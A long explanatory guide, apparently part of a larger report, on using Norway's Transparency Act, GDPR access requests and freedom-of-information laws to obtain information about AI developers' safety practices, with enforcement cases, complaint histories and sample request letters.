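### Does the act reach AI safety?

The act covers a question about AI safety only if the question concerns fundamental human rights or working conditions. Questions about working conditions qualify more easily. AI developers rely on people, many of them employed by contractors in poorer countries, to label training data and review violent or sexual material. A covered company that sells an AI product must be able to explain how it deals with the risks to these workers, as a clothing company must for the people who sew its clothes.

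It is less clear whether the act covers harm from the use of a model. If a chatbot gives a user lethal advice, or a hacker uses a model to shut down a hospital, the right to life is at stake, but the act may not require the company to assess how people use its product.

Several points favour a broad reading. The act's purpose covers harm connected with "the provision of services" as well as the production of goods, and running a chatbot is a service. The act also covers potential harm, and a company must assess harm that it causes or contributes to itself, even if no supplier is involved. The authority lists a service's effects on a local population among the things a person may ask about. KPMG adds that the OECD's 2023 revision of its guidelines clarified what it expects of companies regarding the use of their products and services. KPMG counts this among the changes particularly relevant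 to the act, since the act ties due diligence to those guidelines.

However, the authority's examples of harm are mostly about workers: child labour, forced labour, low wages, unsafe workplaces and missing union rights. Its sample questions also deal mainly with employees and production sites. When a company has neither caused nor contributed to a harm, the authority looks for a link through "the supply chain or business partners", and a stranger who misuses a chatbot is hard to fit into either category. Companies are also unsure where the act draws the line between upstream activity (suppliers) and downstream activity (customers and users), as participants told the ministry at a consultation meeting in November 2024.

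None of the decisions that KPMG lists up to December 2024 settles the point. A question about discrimination by a hiring tool, or about a chatbot's dangerous advice, seems to have a reasonable chance of succeeding, at least if the company runs the service itself. The authority lists discrimination as a harm. A question about help with biological weapons has a weaker chance, because the company would reply that a criminal would be causing the harm. The requester could answer that due diligence must cover potential harm according to its severity, and that few harms are more severe than those from biological weapons.

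Of the six questions about safety practice listed earlier, the one about incidents fits the act best, provided that somebody was harmed. The questions about dangerous abilities, release limits and skipped safety steps fit only under the broad reading. Those about internal deployment and computing power fit worst, although a person may always ask how a company organises its due diligence.

### What the evaluation found

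The ministry began its evaluation in 2024, two years after the act took effect, and published it on June 26, 2025. The evaluation drew on two commissioned studies, a consultation meeting with nearly 60 participants, and 12 written submissions. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, but it is the best available on how companies behave under a law that requires them both to answer requests for information and to publish it.

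KPMG sent a survey to 600 companies covered by the act and received 273 answers, a response rate of 45 percent. The rate was 89 percent among the largest companies but 39 percent among the smaller ones. KPMG warns that companies familiar with the act may be overrepresented, so the results could make businesses look more competent than they are. It also reviewed the accounts that 150 companies had published in the first two years, and held ten individual and group interviews with 35 people in all.

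The consumer research institute SIFO, at Oslo Metropolitan University, studied the people the act is meant to serve. Of the 4,615 people who received its questionnaire in September 2024, 1,719 answered. Only 9 percent knew of the act, though 99 percent thought companies should have to provide information about human rights and working conditions. SIFO also analysed media coverage and interviewed ten civil-society organisations. The interviewees said that a few organisations use the act heavily and that ordinary consumers hardly use it. They thought that learning the rules, framing a request and interpreting the reply was too much to ask of a consumer.

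According to Barne- og familiedepartementet, most companies reported in their annual accounts that they had found no actual or potential harm through their due diligence, and only a few described actual harm. The Consumer Authority considers this implausible. It says a company with no harm or significant risk anywhere in its operations, supply chain or business relationships would be rare, and a company that finds none has good reason to look harder. KPMG found that companies had spent the first two years mostly on policies, risk-mapping systems and the accounts, and less on practical measures.

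One civil-society organisation told the ministry that many companies gave better and more detailed answers when it approached them directly, and it assumed they did so because this is expected under the law. But a few companies never answered, and several times a company answered a different question from the one asked. Other organisations also reported such evasive answers. This testimony comes from people who use the act often and want to keep it. Nobody counted the answers or compared them systematically with the same companies' accounts, though that would be a fairly simple study. The organisation's testimony is more credible because it volunteered the failures along with the successes.

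According to KPMG, some companies had prepared for many requests from civil society but received far fewer than they expected. Journalists have also been slow to use the act. Several who declined an interview with SIFO said they didn't know the act well enough, including some who had used it in their work. However, one media organisation told the ministry that it had built several stories on answers it received under the act.

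Companies received many questions from other companies instead. A company that must investigate its suppliers often sends all of them the same questionnaire, and some senders cite the duty to answer information requests. Software can now send the forms and reminders automatically. Many forms ask for general information that the supplier has already published, and employees have to fill them in by hand because each customer uses a different one. Companies at the consultation meeting called this *skjemavelde*, roughly "rule by forms", and said it took time away from improving conditions. The ministry replied that sending standard forms to every supplier goes against the act's intention. But some companies found information requests useful when a supplier would not otherwise answer, and a ban on requests between companies would take away that option.

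### Lager 157: two unanswered requests

The clothing retailer Lager 157 was the first company the Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet) decided to fine for failing to answer a request for information. The decision, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* (2024), shows how slowly a single request can move through the system.

Framtiden i våre hender ("the future in our hands"), a Norwegian campaign group, sent Lager 157 a request on August 2, 2023. The company did not answer within the three-week deadline. The authority raised the matter with the company in November and closed the case in February 2024, because Lager 157 had admitted the failure, documented improvements and set up internal routines. The authority warned that it might check on the company again.

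Less than two months later, on April 22, 2024, a private individual asked Lager 157 for information for a school assignment. The company replied the same day without providing the information, and the authority took the reply as evidence that the company did not intend to provide any. The company missed the deadline again. On June 12, the authority announced that it planned to impose a fine. Lager 157 says it answered the individual on June 20, but it gave the authority no proof.

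The company argued that its staff had not recognised either message as an information request, that the fine was meant for more serious and systematic violations, and that two separate mistakes did not amount to consistent misconduct. It also said that the second message's subject line lacked the word "Åpenhetsloven", the act's Norwegian name, but the authority found the word there. The authority replied that companies must train their staff to recognise requests, that ignorance of the law is no excuse when it results from carelessness, and that in both cases the company gave the requester nothing until the authority stepped in. On September 25, 2024, nearly fourteen months after the first request, it fined the company NOK 450,000, about 0.2 percent of the company's income for 2023.

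Lager 157 appealed and won, so it did not have to pay the fine. Both sides agreed that the company had broken the law twice. The act permits fines for "repeated" breaches, but on February 12, 2025 the Market Council ruled that this wording did not make it clear enough that two breaches qualify.

The authority takes the ruling to mean that three breaches are enough for a fine. A company can therefore ignore two people before it risks a fine, and neither of them may know about the other. After a single breach, the authority can still order the company to answer and impose a penalty if it disobeys. But the order mainly produces the answer the company was already required to give, so the company loses little by waiting for it.

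### Clockwork Bemanning: three missing accounts

The authority applied its new reading on January 22, 2026, when it fined Clockwork Bemanning, a company that supplies temporary construction workers, NOK 150,000. Forbrukertilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr for brudd på åpenhetsloven* (2026) bases the fine on the company's failure to publish its annual account by the deadlines in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The decision does not involve any unanswered information request.

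The authority found the first breach in September 2023 while checking the websites of many randomly selected companies. It wrote to Clockwork by email and post, checked the website again in May and July 2024, sent another letter in April 2025 and checked twice more that year. The company said the letters had never reached it and an employee had thought the email was a scam. The authority replied that it had used the address in the public register, and that the company was responsible for receiving its post there.

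Clockwork also argued that it had become too small for the act, as its sales had fallen to NOK 49 million and its assets to NOK 17.5 million in 2024. This argument failed under the two-year rule because 2024 was the first year the company fell below two of the thresholds. Because AI developers grow fast, the rule would more often affect them by delaying their duties after they pass the thresholds.

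The maximum fine is 4 percent of annual turnover or NOK 25 million, whichever is higher. The authority considered the breaches fairly serious but set the fine at 0.3 percent of turnover, partly because it had never before proposed a fine for missing accounts and partly because the company's finances had weakened. Clockwork published an account after receiving notice of the fine and had until February 20, 2026 to appeal.

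A missing account is as easy to spot as a missing safety framework, and the authority could document all three breaches without a complaint. It learns of an unanswered request only if the requester or someone else reports it, so the duty to publish is probably easier to enforce than the duty to answer. But the authority fined Clockwork for publishing nothing, which is much simpler to prove than publishing an account that leaves out known harm.

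### Changes to the act

Norway amended the act when it adopted the EU's rules on corporate sustainability reporting, which took effect there in November 2024. The ministry left further changes to a later consultation paper. It is considering whether to extend due diligence to environmental harm, make companies disclose where their goods are produced, and change the size thresholds. The thresholds in Norway's Accounting Act have since risen to NOK 168 million in sales and NOK 84 million in assets, and several participants in the consultation wanted the thresholds in the two laws to match. That would exempt many smaller companies from the Transparency Act, probably including some Norwegian subsidiaries of AI developers.

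KPMG thought it very likely that Norway would have to amend the act to accommodate an EU directive on due diligence. The directive applies to far fewer companies than the act and gives the public no general right to ask them questions. The EU has since simplified and delayed it. According to the Norwegian Consumer Authority, member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and its rules will apply from July 2029. Civil-society organisations have urged the Norwegian government not to weaken the right to information when it implements the directive.

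In its January 2026 Clockwork decision, the authority still applied the original thresholds and the June 30 deadline. It is worth checking the current text of sections 2, 3, 6 and 7 in Lovdata, the Norwegian legal database, before sending a request.

### A sample request about an AI product

A Norwegian insurer might offer an app with an AI health adviser built on a foreign developer's model. If the developer has no taxable presence in Norway, a request under the Transparency Act goes to the insurer, which must comply whatever its size.

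> Subject: Information request under the Transparency Act (åpenhetsloven)
>
> Under section 6 of the Transparency Act, I request information on how you address actual and potential harm to fundamental human rights and decent working conditions in connection with the AI health adviser in your app.
>
> 1. What have you found about the pay, working hours and health of the people who label data or review harmful material for the model behind the adviser? In which countries do they work, and what have you done about any problems?
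>
> 2. Before you launched the adviser, did you or your supplier test whether it gives advice that could endanger a user's life? Please give the date and result of the latest test, and the result that would make you withdraw the adviser.
>
> 3. Which potential harms to users have you assessed, and how did you rate the severity and probability of each?
>
> 4. On December 4, 2026 a newspaper reported that the adviser had told a customer to stop taking prescribed heart medicine. What did you find when you investigated, what have you changed, and do you know of similar cases?
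>
> Please answer each question separately. If you withhold anything, state the legal basis for that part and answer the rest. If your supplier holds the information, please obtain it.

The first question falls most clearly within the act. It asks for countries rather than contractors' names because of how requests for supplier lists have fared. The second and third depend more on the broad reading, but the third uses the vocabulary of due diligence, so an insurer that has done its due diligence should have the ratings on file. The fourth describes an actual event, so the insurer can't claim to be unaware of it after reading the question. If the bad advice also counts as harm to a fundamental human right, the four grounds for refusal no longer apply. Numbering the questions makes it easier to see which one the company has avoided.

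If the insurer receives the request on Monday, January 11, 2027, the latest dates are as follows.

| Date | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | The insurer answers, refuses with a legal basis, or announces an extension with a reason and a new date |
| February 22, 2027 | The requester demands fuller reasons, if a refusal arrived on February 1 |
| March 11, 2027 | The insurer answers, if it extended the deadline |
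| March 15, 2027 | The insurer gives its fuller reasons, if it received the demand on February 22 |

In the Lager 157 case, the authority dated each breach to the day after the three weeks ended, which here would be February 2. The requester should keep a copy of the request and proof of when it arrived.

### Contesting a refusal

A requester who receives a refusal should first demand fuller reasons. This is free, and it forces the company to commit to an argument that the requester can attack. If the company calls the request unclear, it should have asked for clarification before refusing. If it calls the request unreasonable, the requester can ask why an extension to two months would not have been enough. If it claims a trade secret, it should explain how an answer would hurt it competitively and why it could not leave out the secret and answer the rest. If it says that harm to users is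 outside the act, the requester can cite the act's purpose, the 2023 change to the OECD guidelines and the authority's example about services.

If a company's answer is evasive, the requester can send a follow-up that quotes the original question and points out what is missing. Depending on the circumstances, the company may treat the follow-up as a new request with a new deadline.

The next step is to report the company to the authority, with the request, the reply and the dates. The authority does not have to pursue every report, and the organisations that SIFO interviewed complained that it took up few cases and handled them slowly. Nordea's questioner appealed against a decision not to pursue a report and lost. Reporting is still worthwhile, because the authority registers each report and considers them all when it decides where to focus. A fine also now seems to require three breaches,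 so reporting an ignored request may add one that would otherwise be missed.

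## Asking a developer for your own data under the GDPR

Norway's Transparency Act allows broad questions but covers few AI developers. The GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based, so it applies to all the large chatbot providers. But it lets people ask only about their own personal data, meaning information that relates to them and could identify them.

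A request for your own data under Article 15 of the GDPR is called an access request. AI developers receive many of these. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024. Probably few of those users were investigating AI safety.

### What Article 15 gives

A company that receives an access request must say whether it holds or uses the person's data and, if so, supply a copy. In a case about a credit agency, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, so a general description is not enough.

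The company must also explain what it does with the data. According to The DPO Centre's *Article 15*, this includes how long the company will keep the data, where it came from if the person did not provide it, and, at least for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the GDPR also covers the company's purposes and the recipients of the data. In another 2023 case, the CJEU held that a person can usually insist on the recipients' names instead of broad categories such as "service providers".

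An access request shows how a developer's systems treated one person, which can include how its safeguards treated them. Nothing on the list concerns how the developer tests its models or decides to release them.

### Deadlines, refusals and complaints

The company has one month to answer. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has sent several, but it must explain the delay to the person within the first month. The first copy is free. If the company reasonably doubts who is writing, it can ask for proof of identity, since sending a chat history to a stranger would be a serious breach.

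A company can refuse a request, or charge a fee, if it shows that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can also refuse if it shows that it cannot identify the person in its data, which matters for training data. It can withhold details, including trade secrets, if disclosing them would harm other people's rights, but the GDPR's preamble says it should not refuse all information on this ground. A company that refuses must give its reasons within a month and tell the person about their right to complain.

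A person can complain free of charge to the data protection authority in their own country. If the company's main EU office is in another country, that country's authority takes the lead. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Authorities can order a company to answer and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The person can also go to court. According to *Access, Abuse, Damages*, a note by the law firm E+H on a 2026 CJEU ruling, a breach of the right of access can by itself support a claim for damages.

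Complaints are slow to resolve. The Vienna privacy group noyb, which brings many of the best-known GDPR complaints, listed 890 cases in October 2026, and 408 of them were still pending. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) describes a new source of work for the Irish authority, whose commissioners have asked people to "submit something short and to the point".

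### Account and chat records

A chatbot provider must supply the person's prompts, the model's replies, uploaded files, account details and any logs it links to the account. This data is easy to supply because the provider already stores it under the user's name. OpenAI offers an export tool inside ChatGPT and a separate privacy portal.

OpenAI reports that it denied 534 of the requests it received in 2024, about one in 3,000, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. That speed suggests software answered most of them with a standard export. The company counts together all requests completed "in whole or in part", so the figures do not show how many people received everything they were entitled to. An independent study that sent test requests to several AI developers and counted the full answers would be better evidence, but one from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find.

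A standard export may also leave out the explanations that Article 15 requires, such as who has received the data. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats, so a user could ask which outside companies have had access to their conversations.

### Safety flags and reviewers' notes

Providers run software that looks for dangerous or forbidden uses, and employees or contractors may then read what it flags. A flag on an account, a risk score or a reviewer's note relates to an identifiable user, so it is very probably personal data. In the closest precedent, from 2017, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. The provider must therefore supply such records in principle, though it could leave out a reviewer's name or a detail that reveals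 a trade secret. It would probably also argue that disclosing flags helps people evade detection.

There is little public evidence of what providers actually supply. A person who wants these records should ask for them by name, because a provider can answer a general request with the standard export. One possible wording is:

> Please include any safety or moderation labels, risk scores and reviewers' notes linked to my account or conversations, and any action you took because of them. Please also name each outside company whose staff could read my conversations.

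Flags on a user's conversations are the part of an access request most closely related to safety practice. If a developer's safety framework says that the company monitors for attempts to make biological weapons, a biology teacher whose response shows that innocent questions were flagged has evidence that some monitoring takes place. A response that reports no flags is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have deleted them or had no reason to create any.

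### Training data and model weights

If a developer trained a model on text about a person, that text is personal data too. The person can ask for a copy but will rarely get one. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which describes a complaint against OpenAI's Irish company, gives the best account of why.

In June 2023, the person had asked OpenAI for, among other things, all their personal data used to train any model, the legal ground for using it, and the names of third parties that had supplied or received their data. They were dissatisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The complaint reached Ireland in April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI that September. In October 2024, sixteen months after the request, OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held, said who it had shared data with, and explained that it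 trains on publicly available information on the internet.

The person replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained that its training data is unstructured, does not link information to particular identities, and has no index like a search engine's. The company said it could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, and had found no instance of this person's. It conceded that such a search would not find everything about someone.

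It is technically difficult for a developer to find everything its training data contains about one person. A search for a common name would return text about thousands of other people with the same name, and a text can describe "the mayor's eldest daughter" without naming her. To give each person a complete answer, a developer would have to work out who every passage is about and build a vast file on people who never used its product. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra data just to identify people. But the person making the request can supply information that makes a search possible, so it helps to list old email addresses, usernames and the web pages where their data appears.

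OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The DPC considered the dispute apparently resolved and asked the person to say if they disagreed. It got no reply and closed the case as settled. The record mentions no answer to the question about the legal ground, and the DPC never decided whether searching for one email address was enough. Even so, the public now knows something specific about how OpenAI handles training data because one person asked and kept complaining, and the DPC published the result.

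A model's weights are harder still to search. Training adjusts billions of numbers in response to the whole data set, so a person's birthday isn't stored in any single place, even if the model can state it correctly. Authorities have disagreed on whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, decided later that year that the answer depends on the model. On Hamburg's view there is nothing in the weights to request, but if that view is wrong, the developer may owe an answer that it has no good way of producing.

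### What the model says about a person

A chatbot can also produce statements about people who have never used it. The provider must supply replies saved in the requester's own account. Replies to other users about the requester may also be personal data, but they are in those users' private conversations, and finding them raises the same problems as searching training data. The provider has no record of what the model would say about the requester in future. The practical solution is for the requester to ask the chatbot several times and save the replies, because they can vary.

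An Austrian public figure asked OpenAI for his data after ChatGPT repeatedly got his birthday wrong. According to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, noyb alleged that OpenAI told him it could not correct the data and failed to disclose what data it processed, where it came from or who received it.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it gave his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children, but falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of them (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*). An access request might help show where the true details came from, but it probably could not explain the false conviction, which need not correspond to anything in the training data.

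### Complaints against AI developers

noyb took the birthday case to the Austrian authority on April 29, 2024. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows what happened next. The authority tried to arrange a settlement, and in June OpenAI sent the man a reply that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not its alone to handle. The Irish DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending about nineteen months after filing, and there is no sign of a decision since.

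noyb's complaint about Holmen, filed in March 2025, concerns accuracy and not access. It has also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending twenty months after filing.

Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. The breached articles listed in Chiara (2025) include those on transparency and accuracy but not Article 15. A Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, according to AI CERTs, a training company. So none of these cases has settled how thoroughly a developer must search its training data, and a developer that offers to look for an email address has little reason to do more.

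### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling on automated decisions

The right to an explanation of automated decisions looks more promising for safety, because it concerns how a system works. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after she failed an automated creditworthiness assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She had failed despite having a good credit score, and she wanted to know why (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

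The court ruled on February 27, 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this right belongs to the person the decision is about. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and sending a complicated formula would not satisfy the duty. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, for example that she would have passed with a longer payment history.

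Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the court did not let the company decide that itself. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (Arthur Cox, 2025) explains that a company making this claim must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This review is a stronger check than the American safety laws place on redactions. The court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

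However, the ruling does not give people access to a developer's safety tests. The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions about the person asking that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A developer testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is not making a decision about a particular customer and does not need that customer's data. The decision to release the model affects everyone, but people make that decision, and it is not about any particular person.

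An automatic account ban may entitle the user to an explanation if its effect is serious enough. If safety software closes the account of a programmer whose business depends on the model, the provider may have to explain what conduct led to the ban and how. The argument is weaker for somebody who used the chatbot for recipes. A provider could also argue that the decision wasn't fully automated because an employee reviewed it, but a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends may not be enough to avoid the duty. In a 2023 case on credit scores, the CJEU treated the score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily.

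### Pooling many people's answers

One person's data seldom reveals how a system works. A ride-hailing driver who earns less this year than last cannot tell whether the company changed its pay formula or the driver worked quieter hours. With records from hundreds of drivers, a researcher can compare pay for similar trips before and after a change.

Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with drivers and union organisers to study Uber in the UK, which kept the right of access after leaving the EU. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who had used that right to obtain their records from the company. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of the fares rose. Pay also became less predictable, and drivers spent longer waiting for work. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not be typical, but comparing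 the same company before and after the change is still informative.

Drivers also had to go to court to get some of their data. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work. The court rejected the argument that the drivers had abused the right of access by acting together.

People who help to train AI have begun to use the same method. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) analyses how content moderators and data labellers are employed, partly from material that workers obtained through access requests. It found at least one outsourcing centre doing such work in 43 of 55 African countries. Much larger projects are possible. Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Google, has more than 900,000 freelance workers on its Outlier platform, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally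 surveils European platform workers*. In October 2026, noyb and its partners filed five complaints against the company over its monitoring of workers.

A few hundred chatbot users could do the same for AI safety by requesting their conversations, safety flags and reviewers' notes and giving them to a research group. If the provider supplied the flags, the group could estimate how often the provider's software missed conversations that broke the rules, and how long a person took to review the ones it caught. The group could also check whether the software works as well in Polish as in English, or whether flags became rarer after the provider released a new model. It could then compare its results with the model card's description of the safeguards.

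Such a project would have more trouble finding relevant data than the drivers did. Every driver has trips to report, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, and those who do are unlikely to volunteer. The researchers would have to write their own test questions, which could break the provider's terms and get their accounts closed. The project would also show only how safeguards work on a released product, not whether the developer skipped a test or has a model that only its staff use.

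### Limits on abusive requests

Under current law, a person's motive for requesting their data rarely matters. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could use an access request to obtain dental records for a possible malpractice claim. The court has since set a limit, in a case where a man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and sent an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, and he sought damages. The optician argued that he was known for doing this to other companies.

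The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), issued on March 19, allows a company to refuse even a first request if the person's sole purpose is to claim compensation afterwards. The company must prove the abuse to a high standard, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Data Subject Access Request Can Be Refused as Excessive* (2026). The law firm also warns companies not to use the ruling to deny requests that are merely challenging. The ruling should pose little risk to a person who wants to know how a chatbot provider flagged their account.

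The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws proposed in November 2025, would go much further. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that it would allow access requests only for data protection purposes. A provider could then argue that volunteers in a safety study, or drivers investigating their pay, were not trying to protect their data.

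The member states appear to prefer a narrower rule. A June 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would require the company to show an "abusive intention". Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit and sending many near-identical requests just to cause harm. A pooled study in which each volunteer sends one request for their own data should not count as abusive under that rule. The draft also mentions requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a developer might use this wording against someone who is suing it and wants evidence.

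The member states agreed their final position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing right applies until a final text takes effect.

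The UK has already changed its version of the GDPR. Its chapter *Rights of the data subject* now entitles people only to what a company can find through a reasonable and proportionate search. This should make little difference for chat records, but it will help a developer that declines to search its training data for anything beyond an email address.

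## Asking a government for what developers have told it

Government files may contain some of a developer's test results or its letters to officials, and the way to ask for them is a freedom-of-information (FOI) request. An access request under the GDPR produces only the requester's own data.

FOI laws exist so that people can check how officials use public power and money, so they cover public bodies and, with narrow exceptions, leave out companies. According to the Council of Europe's *Baseline Evaluation Report* (2024), Norway's law covers a company if public authorities control more than half the votes in it, but not if it competes with private companies on equal terms. American and British law also cover records that a contractor keeps on a public body's behalf. No government controls OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in this way, so a requester has to find a public body that holds the developer's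 documents.

### Where the papers are

The institutes that test models for governments probably hold the most useful records. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models before release and has published reports on them. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause those reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. If the story, which relied on unnamed sources, is right, an FOI request may be the only way for an outsider to see a review that CAISI has finished but not published.

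Records of newer American tests will be harder to obtain. In a letter about the reported pause, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) notes that the same order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. FOI law exempts properly classified records from release.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so requests go to those parent bodies.

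Regulators hold the documents that developers must file by law, but much of that material is exempt from disclosure. Regulators' correspondence with developers is more useful to request. If an attorney general asked a developer why it skipped a test, the letter and the reply are records in that office, although the office usually has grounds to withhold them while an investigation is open. Procurement offices hold contracts, bids and security questionnaires. A developer that says little in public about its testing may have told a government customer more, since the customer could refuse to sign without an answer. Ministries hold meeting notes, briefing papers and letters from lobbyists.

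The American law covers two White House offices that work on AI, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It does not cover Congress, the courts or White House staff who only advise the president.

### Naming the records

A public body has to search for records but doesn't have to compose answers to questions. A request that asks "Is this model safe?" will fail, but an official can search for "the final report of your tests of this model, completed in May 2026". A good request names the type of document, who wrote or received it, and a range of dates. News stories, lists of ministers' meetings, and model cards that mention government testing can supply these details.

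The US nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a useful model for American requests. The nonprofit asked four agencies for six kinds of record and tied its requests to dated public events. It told the agencies to release whatever they could separate from exempt passages, list each withheld record with the reason, forward the request if another agency held the records, and disclose their search terms. It asked for a fee waiver but agreed to pay up to $100 if the agencies refused. A person without lawyers should probably ask for less, because the letter also covers text messages, voicemails and every email attachment, which makes the search slow.

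A shorter request could concern an event Protect Democracy describes in its letter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to suspend, within ninety minutes, worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS lifted the restrictions entirely on June 30.

> Under the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552, I request (1) the directive that BIS sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; (2) any document that Anthropic sent to BIS between June 12 and June 30, 2026 describing tests of either model or safeguards on it; and (3) the final decision to lift the restrictions, with any stated reasons. Please release every part that is not exempt, in electronic form, and list each record you withhold with the exemption you rely on. I will pay up to $25; please contact me before exceeding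 that.

The second item covers what the developer told officials about safety. BIS would probably resist this request most, because the export-control statute has its own confidentiality clause. The first and third items cover government decisions, which BIS would find harder to call a company's secrets.

### Deadlines, exemptions and appeals

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
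|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Freedom of Information Act | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Regulation 1049/2001 |
| Who may ask | Anyone | Anyone | EU citizens and residents; the Commission has also accepted requests from others |
| Deadline | 20 working days | 20 working days | 15 working days from registration |
| Extension | 10 working days in unusual circumstances | A reasonable time to weigh the public interest | 15 working days in exceptional cases |
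| Trade secrets and commercial harm | Exemption 4 | Section 43 | Article 4(2) |
| Information given in confidence | Exemption 4, if commercial | Section 41 | No separate ground; usually Article 4(2) |
| Security | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 | Article 4(1) |
| Internal deliberation | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Article 4(3) |
| First appeal | To the agency, which must allow at least 90 days | Internal review, normally within 40 working days | "Confirmatory application" within 15 working days |
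| Next step | Federal court | The information regulator, then a tribunal | The EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman |

Under American law, a requester who can show a "compelling need" may ask for expedited processing, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. If the agency misses the main deadline for answering the request, the requester can sue without appealing first.

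Exemption 4 protects developers most directly. The Supreme Court widened it in 2019, when it ruled that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. Most unpublished safety tests would meet that description. The agency no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. It normally consults the company before releasing its documents, and the company can sue to prevent the release. Requesters can counter with a 2016 amendment, which lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It is worth asking the agency what harm it foresees.

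Under many British exemptions, including those for commercial interests, national security and policy advice, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger. Section 41, on confidences, has no such test, but it applies only if the developer could win a claim for breach of confidence, and a strong enough public interest in disclosure would defeat that claim. Section 23 is stricter and exempts anything that came from the security services or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which could cover information about cyber tests done with their help. The AI Security Institute can also use section 22A, which protects unfinished research intended for publication if early release would cause damage. A central government department can refuse any request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, which is another reason to ask for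 a few named documents.

The European Commission must consult a developer before releasing documents the developer gave it, unless it is clear that they should be released or withheld. The exceptions to disclosure for commercial interests and internal deliberation don't apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but the exception for public security still does. EU courts also let the Commission presume that whole files from some kinds of investigation are confidential, without examining each document. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for an investigation under the AI Act.

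In Norway anyone, including foreigners, may request government documents, and the constitution guarantees this right. The Norwegian act covers documents that an agency has received or written, so a requester can ask for a developer's letter to a ministry. Public bodies also keep public journals of their correspondence, where a requester can look up a developer's name and order a particular letter. Agencies must withhold trade secrets, and they may withhold internal documents and material whose release would harm national security. They can also postpone access while the papers in a case give a directly misleading picture, though Norway told the Council of Europe that this is very rare. An agency must answer without undue delay, and if it hasn't answered after five working days, the requester can appeal as if it had refused.

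### How long answers take

Norwegians need that last rule fairly often. For *Når du ikke engang får svar* (2025) ("when you don't even get an answer"), the Norwegian press association, Norsk Presseforbund, asked the country's county governors, who hear appeals against municipalities, for their records of complaints about unanswered FOI requests. Nine governors supplied records, which showed 443 complaints in 2024. A tenth said it could not find the cases in its systems. Most of the complaints came from private individuals. One man waited more than six months for documents about noise from a development next to his home, and got them soon after he complained to the governor. Norway's parliamentary ombudsman says most requests should take no more than three working days.

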